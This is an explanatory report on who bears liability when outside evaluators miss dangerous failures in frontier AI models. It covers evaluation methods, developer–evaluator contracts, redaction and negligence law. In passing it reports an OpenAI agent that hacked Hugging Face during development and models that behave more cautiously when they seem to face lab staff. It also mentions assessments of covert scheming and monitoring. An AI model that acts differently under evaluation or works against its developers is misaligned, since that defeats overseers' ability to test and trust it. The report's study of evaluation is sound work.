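# Who is responsible when an outside AI evaluator misses a dangerous failure

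## What outside evaluators do and how they can miss a failure

An outside AI evaluator is a person or organization that tests an AI company's models or reviews its safety practices without being part of the company. Developers of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, bring in evaluators to look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to test whether safeguards work. If an evaluator misses a problem and the model then does serious harm, whether the developer, the evaluator, an insurer or the people harmed bear the cost depends on contracts, negligence law and a handful of new or proposed statutes.

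Four parties matter in this report. The developer builds the model and decides whether to release it. The evaluator examines the model or the company and reports, usually to the developer, which sometimes also pays for the work. The injured party usually has no contract with either and may never have heard of the evaluator's report. It might be a hospital whose computers an attacker locked with the model's help, and the hospital bears the loss unless a rule or contract shifts the loss to someone else. The state writes the rules on who can sue whom, and it can also require evaluations, license evaluators or test models itself.

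A "missed failure" here means a dangerous capability, behavior or weakness that was present or foreseeable when the evaluator reported but was not disclosed in the report. The term includes failures the evaluator saw but left out, as well as those it never saw.

### Kinds of evaluation

Five quite different activities go by the name of evaluation, and a clean result means something different in each.

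The most familiar kind of outside evaluation is the contracted model test, in which a developer gives an evaluator access to a model and the evaluator runs prepared tasks on it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post the British government's AI Security Institute published before February 2025, describes the usual tests. They include question sets whose answers another model grades, "capture the flag" exercises in which the model works as an agent to find something hidden in a target computer, and studies that compare people using AI with people using only ordinary tools such as internet search. The evaluator can then claim that a particular version of the model, with particular settings, got a certain score on those tasks. The institute warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

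A red-teamer attacks the model to find harmful behavior or weak safeguards. The institute's experts either worked through the steps of a set scenario, such as a particular crime, or started from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explored how far the model would get. Red-teaming goes deeper than automated testing but covers less, and the institute usually tried each scenario only once. It can prove that a model has a problem, but when an attack fails, the red-teamer can claim only that this much effort was not enough.

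An audit examines the company as much as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organization that runs it. An audit can combine the two. The auditor reads documents and logs, interviews staff, and signs a conclusion that the company did what it said or met a stated standard. The standard is the weak point, because nobody has yet settled what a rigorous AI audit involves, as Krywko reported in September 2026 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

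An independent verification organization, or IVO, is a private body that a government licenses or designates to do this work. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the job as verifying that a developer follows the law on safety protocols. An IVO's conclusion would carry official weight that a private report lacks, even if the two examinations were identical. IVOs are still mostly at the planning stage. Virginia is studying how to license them, and California has asked a state agency to convene working groups on standards for them.

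Finally, researchers test released products without asking permission. Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. With that access, researchers can claim that a customer could get the product to do a certain thing on a certain day, but they can say little about what lies behind the filters. They haven't promised anyone a complete search, so their legal risk comes mainly from the testing itself.

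### Who evaluates frontier models, and who has to

Most outside evaluation is voluntary in late 2026. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's testing center examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). That center, now called CAISSI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Britain's institute also tests American models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with it but dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times'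 *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are probably the best-known private evaluators. All three, along with the company Goodfire, now have agreements to work as embedded assessors at OpenAI. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. These pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

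Illinois is the clear exception. Its governor signed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the core that all three states' laws share is transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the code for not specifying what this means in practice.

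### What a test can prove

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 times to break into a test server. A single success shows that the model can do it, but 200 failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. If the model's true success rate is one in a hundred and the attempts are independent, the evaluator will see no successes about 13% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times), while an attacker who makes a thousand attempts can expect about ten. These figures hold only if the attacker uses the evaluator's prompts and tools. A better prompt, some extra training, or software that lets the model check its work and retry may raise a success rate of zero to one that is useful to an attacker.

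A test can show that an AI system has a capability, but it can't show that the system lacks one. More testing reduces the doubt without removing it. About two years ago, the AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. Methods have improved since then, but better methods can't overcome this limit because it is a matter of logic.

### Five ways a failure goes unreported

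Evaluators often miss a failure because nobody tested the part of the system where it occurred. An evaluator who examines the finished version of a chatbot learns little about research models running inside the company, variants for particular customers, or the security of the files that hold the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes a case from earlier that year, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the final version, so testing that version could not have caught it. Tests can also be too narrow within a single subject. The British institute found that a model's performance varied greatly from one area of hacking to another, so evaluators can infer little about the other areas from a poor score in one. The developer is best placed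 to prevent this kind of miss because only it has the full list of what it runs.

An evaluator may also test for the right ability but fail to bring it out. Evaluators call the work of drawing out what a model can do "elicitation", and the institute conceded that its results were still far from what a motivated attacker could achieve. Models may also behave differently when tested. In a Transluce study from August 2026, which Krywko describes, researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the model answered apparent AI lab employees more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person, but this no longer happens with newer models. Elicitation is the evaluator's job, so the evaluator is best placed to prevent this kind of miss. It is harder to say whether a careful evaluator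 would have done better, since Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, says the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

Lack of access is a separate cause, though from outside it can look the same. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, their term for dangerous capabilities that a test fails to detect. Time matters as much as access. Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Documents alone may not help either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million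 documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mostly need access to people. Because the developer grants access and sets the schedule, preventing these failures is mainly its responsibility.

Evaluators also find some failures that the public report then plays down or omits. How often this happens is unknown. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information, and that outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Some redaction is reasonable, since a report should not publish instructions for defeating a safeguard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting the company redact sensitive material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, was unconvinced and told Krywko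 that redactions would be a political and commercial question. Whoever has the final say over the text, often the developer, could have prevented the omission.

The last possibility is that the report was right when the evaluator wrote it. Developers change their products constantly. They connect a model to a new tool, loosen a filter, or send some users' questions to a different model, and any of these can alter the risk while the model underneath stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and think that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Outsiders can cause the same trouble, for example by publishing a new way around safeguards. But the developer knows when it has changed its own product, and was best placed to order a new test. (A change that nobody could have foreseen at the time of the report falls outside the definition of a missed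 failure, and blaming the evaluator for it would be strange.)

The developer is therefore best able to prevent the miss in three of the five cases, and often in a fourth. This suggests that a rule placing the whole loss on evaluators would often burden the party with less control. It does not excuse an evaluator who reports confident conclusions after four days of testing through a chat window.

### How much an audit can conclude

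A clean report can mean many things, so readers need a way to judge how much to rely on it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they cannot detect | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
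| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly several million dollars a year |
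| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques | Possibly several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 infeasible.

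For liability, the important distinction is between the second and third levels. At the first two levels, auditors look for mistakes and largely assume that the company is not deceiving them. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that within three weeks of testing "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". An auditor who signs that statement has not promised to detect lies, but the public may well think so. Financial auditors have long faced the same misunderstanding, because people believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud when the auditors' actual mandate is more modest. The levels are a proposal by researchers and do not bind courts, but a court could use them as a standard for assessing an evaluator's statements.

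### The legal words

Go back to the hospital, and suppose that the attacker used a model about which an evaluator had signed exactly that sentence.

The hospital's natural claim against the evaluator is negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. The hospital has to show that a reasonably careful evaluator would have found or disclosed the problem, and that this would have made a difference, perhaps because the developer would have held the model back. It also has to show that the evaluator owed it a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care toward a particular person or group. Without that duty, the claim fails even if the testing was careless. A claim against the developer also requires a duty, but the evaluator is one step further from the harm.

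Legislators can change these odds. The proposed FRONTIER Act would create verifier immunity, a statutory rule that bars claims against a licensed evaluator for harm from a system it assessed. Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, a court treats a certified developer as careful unless the hospital proves otherwise. A testing safe harbor is a promise or law that protects people from legal action for testing a system in good faith. Unlike immunity, it would not help an evaluator who tested with full permission and missed the problem. European law adds the notified body, a private organization that an EU member state designates to certify products before sale.

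The remaining terms are part of the contract between developer and evaluator. An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay losses or claims that fall on the other. If the developer has indemnified the evaluator and the hospital wins against the evaluator, the developer pays, provided it still has the money. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. With a cap of $500,000, a developer that lost $50 million over the attack could recover at most one percent of that from the evaluator. Because the hospital never agreed to the cap, the evaluator may try to protect itself from outsiders' claims with a non-reliance clause, which states that only the client may rely on the report.

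## What contracts between developers and evaluators say

A contract between a developer and an evaluator sets what the evaluator may examine, what it may publish, and who pays if something goes wrong. Since October 2026, developers and evaluators have disclosed a fair amount about the first two and almost nothing about the third. No developer or evaluator of frontier models appears to have published a warranty, an indemnity, a liability cap or a non-reliance clause. Working out who would pay for the attack on the hospital therefore means reasoning from the published terms and from similar contracts in other trades, mainly security testing and financial auditing. Those trades are an imperfect guide. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that even the best outside AI assessments lacked features that are standard in more established industries.

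### The agreements that are partly public

Anthropic's agreement with METR seems to leave the evaluator the most freedom. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has "employee-like access" and will publish the results of its own risk assessments. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators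 get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements that followed in November, with four organizations, were narrower. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the fullest public account of any of these agreements, that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that the program does not meet Altman's commitment.

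| Agreement | What the evaluator examines | Team and time | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and METR | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six people; the first assessment took eleven weeks | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable; special rule for what employees say |
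| OpenAI and METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is only a preliminary agreement | METR sets priorities within the run OpenAI selected | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
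| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Embedded interpretability researchers | Goodfire will publish some findings, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR had already tried something similar with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR wanted to know how likely AI agents were to misbehave inside the companies that build them. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16.

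METR is a nonprofit and can't compel a company to join such an exercise or stay in it, so the terms of withdrawal matter as much as the terms of redaction. If a company may leave without an announcement, readers can't distinguish a developer that METR never approached from one that left after seeing a bad draft. The people harmed later bear the loss, because they had no report to warn them and have no published statement to hold against anyone.

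### Scope, access and time

The scope clause lists the models and risks that the evaluator will examine, and it is probably the evaluator's best protection. Suppose the contract covers only hacking by the released model, but the person who attacked the hospital used a variant that the developer had built for one customer. The evaluator has kept its promise, so the developer has no contract claim against it. The developer bears the loss, or the hospital does if it can't win a claim against the developer.

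Published scope statements are often short. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists what the evaluator assessed in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as "Strategic deception, in-context scheming, and sabotage", so readers can't fairly treat that assessment as a finding about ransomware.

Responsibility also depends on who chooses the method. OpenAI has described its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing in which the teams apply their own methods. An evaluator with that freedom bears more responsibility if the method was poor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes confirmatory assessments, in which the outside evaluator checks how the developer ran its own tests and whether those tests support its conclusions. In that case, the developer is mostly at fault if its method had a flaw that no competent evaluator would have spotted.

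Access clauses allocate blame in much the same way. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This disclosure could be useful evidence, because a developer that refused to show an evaluator its monitoring records has little ground to complain that the evaluator overlooked what was in them.

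Access to employees has caused the most argument. Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation gets substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. "They tell you what you're missing," Von Arx said of interviews with employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The reply is reasonable for a first attempt, but it leaves OpenAI in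 control of which employees evaluators can interview.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has pointed out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The time allowed for an evaluation is the easiest contract term to state and perhaps the easiest to forget when reading the conclusion. METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, but it had the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An evaluator that accepts a short deadline and reports it has told the developer how limited the evidence is, and the developer releases the model at its own risk. If the evaluator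 accepts the deadline but writes as though it had enough time, it takes on some of that risk.

### Confidentiality and redaction

No extra testing can cure the kind of missed failure that a confidentiality clause creates.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for two weeks, but Apollo can't get the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story. Apollo can't report that the monitor was off, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

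Transluce accepted a stricter limit. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish anything about its results on such models. It otherwise has editorial control. The restriction could cover serious dangers, since Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise during internal use.

However, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or redaction to that committee. If the findings included a warning about a harm that later occurred, OpenAI could not easily argue that it didn't know. Private disclosure therefore shifts responsibility toward the developer, but it doesn't help outsiders protect themselves beforehand.

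METR's November report on Anthropic shows how much a developer can redact even under narrow categories. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times was also plausible. METR said that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence it had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied in a letter of December 4 that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026). White refused to give the committee the unredacted report, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

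The report was about the pace of research, so this is not a case of a missed failure. But a reassuring report written under the same terms would be just as hard to check.

Redaction can also change the tone of a finding without making it false. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared this statement with the private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

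An evaluator that sees both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can at least tell readers where they differ. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on evidence that was not public. The marks show readers where they are relying on METR's word, though readers still can't check the evidence themselves.

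The hospital would be better placed than the parliamentary committee to get the full report. Once the hospital sues, a court can usually order the developer and the evaluator to hand the report over, if necessary under rules that keep it from the public. A confidentiality clause doesn't normally prevent such an order.

### Review and delay before publication

A developer that sees a report early can correct errors and fix problems before attackers read about them. OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers have long worked this way.

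When an evaluator agrees to delay publication, anyone harmed during the delay bears the loss first. Suppose the evaluator tells the developer on March 1 that a simple trick defeats the model's safeguards and agrees to publish on April 15, but attackers use the trick against a hospital on April 1. The developer should bear the loss rather than the evaluator, because the evaluator told the only party that could fix the problem and the developer kept the model running. The exception is if the evaluator had agreed to warn others or to publish sooner and failed to do so.

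Early review may also lead the developer to rewrite its own claims. METR (2026) responded by publishing both its original review of Anthropic's February report and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, with an appendix on the differences. It promised another update if changes in Anthropic's final text materially affected METR's opinions. This is good practice, partly because it leaves a record of what each party knew and when.

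### Payment and independence

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it did receive free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Anthropic says that, among other conditions, its evaluators must hold no equity in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally.

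Goodfire's position is more commercial. Mowshowitz thought its work looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, so it is hard to tell from this episode how independent it is.

Evaluators can also have non-financial ties to developers. The law professor Evelyn Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight. A month earlier, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too few staff and too little independence, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges relied partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees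 of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

Anthropic's October terms partly answer this objection, because Anthropic has given up its veto and can't simply suppress a bad report. METR still isn't a regulator, since Anthropic chose to let it in and METR can't fine Anthropic or order it to hold back a model. The comparison with financial auditors is a little unfair to METR, because few people outside the AI companies have the skills for this work, and many who do will have friends inside them.

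Whether an evaluator is paid affects how other contract terms work, though it doesn't by itself decide who bears a loss. Security testing firms often cap their liability at the fees they've received. Under such a cap, an evaluator that charges nothing would owe the developer nothing, so the developer couldn't recover any of its loss from the evaluator. An unpaid nonprofit may also have little money to pay an outsider who wins a judgment against it.

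### Warranties, indemnities and caps

The terms below are typical of comparable contracts, and AI developers and evaluators have not disclosed their own. Transluce's published terms do not address liability.

A warranty is a promise that something is true or that work will meet a certain standard. Security testers usually promise to work with reasonable skill and care, and state explicitly that they don't promise to find every weakness. An AI evaluator has even more reason to avoid promising a result. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. The evaluator can promise to run the agreed tests competently and report the results honestly. If it does both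 and still misses the failure, the developer has no warranty claim and bears its own losses. If the evaluator tested the wrong version of the model by mistake, the developer can try to recover its losses from the evaluator, up to any liability cap in the contract.

Either party to a contract can indemnify the other. In security testing, the client commonly agrees to cover claims arising from work it authorized the tester to do. Depending on its wording, this promise may cover damage caused by the test but not a missed failure. A large client may instead demand that the tester cover losses caused by the tester's negligence, which could bankrupt a small evaluator.

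Suppose the hospital loses $20 million and sues both parties. The court finds that both were negligent and that both owed the hospital a duty of care. It assigns 75% of the blame to the developer and 25% to the evaluator, and each has to pay only its own share. The contract then changes who ends up paying:

| Terms between developer and evaluator | Developer's final cost | Evaluator's final cost |
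| --- | --- | --- |
| No terms on liability | $15 million | $5 million |
| Developer indemnifies evaluator for missed failures | $20 million | $0 |
| Evaluator indemnifies developer for missed failures, without a cap | $0 | $20 million |
| Same indemnity from evaluator, capped at $500,000 | $14.5 million | $5.5 million |

In the last row, the developer recovers only $500,000 of its $15 million, but the evaluator still owes the hospital its full $5 million.

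The hospital receives $20 million in every row if both parties can pay. If the evaluator has only $1 million and no insurance, the hospital gets $16 million when the contract has no liability terms. An indemnity from a solvent developer would usually fill the gap, so it can protect the hospital as well as the evaluator. (In some places a court can make either defendant pay the whole sum, and the hospital could then collect the shortfall from the developer anyway.)

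One objection to indemnities from developers is that they give the evaluator more reason to keep the developer happy and less reason to be careful. US securities regulators no longer treat a financial auditor as independent if the client has agreed to cover the auditor's liability for its own negligence. An AI evaluator could have the same protection today without readers of its reports knowing. Publishing the indemnity and the liability cap, even without the rest of the contract, would let readers judge what the evaluator had at stake.

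### What disclaimers do

Evaluators publish disclaimers, though most read more like scientific caveats than legal clauses. When METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, it warned that "higher performance [on benchmarks] is possible with more elicitation effort". It also wrote that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Before starting its assessment, Transluce wrote that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight". The British AI Security Institute calls an independent evaluation a "snapshot" of a system.

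These sentences can shift responsibility from the evaluator to the developer. In its warning about elicitation, METR told OpenAI that the measured score might be too low. If OpenAI had treated the score as an upper limit and later blamed METR, METR could have pointed to the warning. The word "snapshot" similarly puts the risk of later changes on the developer.

A disclaimer doesn't cover every kind of careless work. If an evaluator reports 200 attempts but ran only 20, the report is false even if it warns that testing has limits. Courts are also often reluctant to enforce terms that excuse gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, even between companies that signed them.

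Some statements that sound like disclaimers add to the evaluator's exposure. In its report on the four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This factual assurance makes the report more useful, but it also gives critics a specific claim to disprove.

The non-reliance clause does little to allocate the loss between developer and evaluator, because the client can still rely on the report. It mainly weakens claims by outsiders who base decisions on the report, such as an investor or a company choosing which model to buy. A reader who has seen a clear warning not to rely on a document will struggle to argue that relying on it was reasonable. The clause fits awkwardly with the aims of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which publish reports so that the public can learn from them.

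### Why a contract can't normally remove an outsider's claim

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Two drivers can agree not to sue each other after a crash, but a pedestrian they hit still has a claim. Similarly, the developer and the evaluator can agree on how to split the cost of the attack, but the hospital keeps whatever claim it had against each of them.

If the hospital was also the developer's customer, however, it may have accepted terms of use that cap the developer's liability or send disputes to arbitration. Those terms might also extend to the developer's contractors, including the evaluator. Whether they cover an attack by another user would depend on their wording and on local law. A hospital that had never used the product would not be bound by them.

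The contract can also affect an outsider's claim without binding the outsider. A court deciding whether the evaluator owed the hospital a duty of care may look at what the evaluator agreed to do, and the scope clause is good evidence of that. For example, an evaluator hired to test for deception took on a different job from one hired to decide whether a model was safe to sell to hospitals.

Some legal systems also limit disclaimers. The United Kingdom's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars a business from using a contract term or a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. If a patient died because the attack shut down the hospital's equipment, a non-reliance clause would not defeat a claim that the patient's family otherwise had under UK law.

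## When injured people can sue an evaluator for negligence

The hospital would probably sue the developer first. In American law, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. In one of their examples, which is close to the hospital's case, a company releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people might misuse it, and within months a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think the company could plausibly be liable under existing law.

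A developer may still be liable when a criminal misuses its model to cause harm. Courts now tend to excuse a defendant only if it could not have foreseen the misuse, and AI companies have acknowledged that people may misuse their models. However, some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for shootings the manufacturers could foresee, partly because the judges thought such lawsuits were bad for society. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could differ on AI in the same way.

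Hiring an evaluator is evidence of care, but it does not discharge the developer's duty. The developer still decided what the evaluator could see, how long it had and whether to release the model. Some duties are also "nondelegable", as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Peredia v. HR Mobile Services, Inc.* (2018). An employer, for instance, can't escape responsibility for workplace safety by handing the work to a contractor. No court seems to have decided whether a frontier developer's duty is nondelegable. If it isn't, a developer that hired competent evaluators, gave them what they needed and had no reason to doubt their report might persuade a jury that it was careful. The hospital would then need a claim against the evaluator to recover anything.

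As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an AI evaluator's liability. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the first major batch of injury lawsuits over general-purpose models, and the cases it names, such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, are against developers. Lawyers therefore have to predict how a court would treat an evaluator from cases about testing and certifying other products, including fire extinguishers, shoes, ships and aircraft.

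### Services that protect other people

The hospital must first show that the evaluator owed it a duty of care. The most useful American rule is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute writes and that many courts follow, though it doesn't bind them. The section applies to anyone who undertakes a service for someone else and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect third people or their property. If that person is careless and physical harm results, they are liable to the third person when at least one of these is also true:

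- The carelessness increased the risk of the harm.
- The service was to perform a duty that the client owed to the third person.
- The harm happened because the client or the third person relied on the service.

The rule covers free services as well as paid ones, so METR could not avoid it just by refusing Anthropic's money.

The closest precedent is *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967). In January 1963, a worker was fighting a fire at an apartment complex in Arlington, Virginia, when the extinguisher exploded and injured a colleague, Allen Hempstead. Hempstead sued the manufacturer and Underwriters' Laboratories, a nonprofit testing company that had listed the extinguisher as meeting its standards. The laboratory had not made or sold the extinguisher and had no contract with Hempstead. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware found no earlier decision on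 a testing company's liability, but it applied section 324A and refused to dismiss the claim.

The judge reasoned that the laboratory's careless approval of the extinguisher's design had exposed Hempstead to more risk than a careful review would have. The county's fire code also allowed its fire supervisor to accept a listing as proof that an extinguisher was suitable. The ruling only sent the case to trial, where Hempstead still had to prove that the laboratory had been careless and that this had caused the injury. An AI evaluator does similar work, but few rules yet require developers to get an evaluator's approval before releasing a system.

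It is debatable whether a careless test increases a risk or only fails to remove one. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), Francisco Paz was hurt at an intersection where drivers couldn't see properly. Builders of a nearby condominium had agreed to install traffic signals there but had not finished. The California Supreme Court ruled for the builders because their delay had not made the intersection more dangerous. An evaluator could argue that the model was just as dangerous before the test, which is a good defense if the developer would have released the model without any report. But if the developer was waiting for a clean report, the evaluator helped expose the public to a danger that would otherwise have stayed inside the company.

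*Peredia* illustrates the condition about a client's own duties. Oscar Peredia Jr. died in September 2012 when a tractor hit him at a California dairy. Less than a month earlier, HR Mobile, a consultant that the dairy paid $24,000 a year, had inspected the site and held a safety training session, which the tractor's driver attended. HR Mobile argued that it had only assisted the dairy and had never taken over the dairy's responsibility for safety. The appeal court held that a paid consultant can owe workers a duty even if the employer has delegated only part of its safety work.

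The court also drew on an Arkansas decision in which a consultant owed a duty even though it had no power to carry out its own recommendations. AI evaluators usually can't stop a release either. But other courts have also required that the consultant's work replace the client's own safety work instead of adding to it. Most AI evaluators would escape liability under that stricter rule, since developers run their own tests too. The California judges noted that many of the stricter decisions concerned parent companies and government agencies, and they limited their own ruling to consultants working for pay. An unpaid evaluator might therefore persuade a court to apply the stricter rule.

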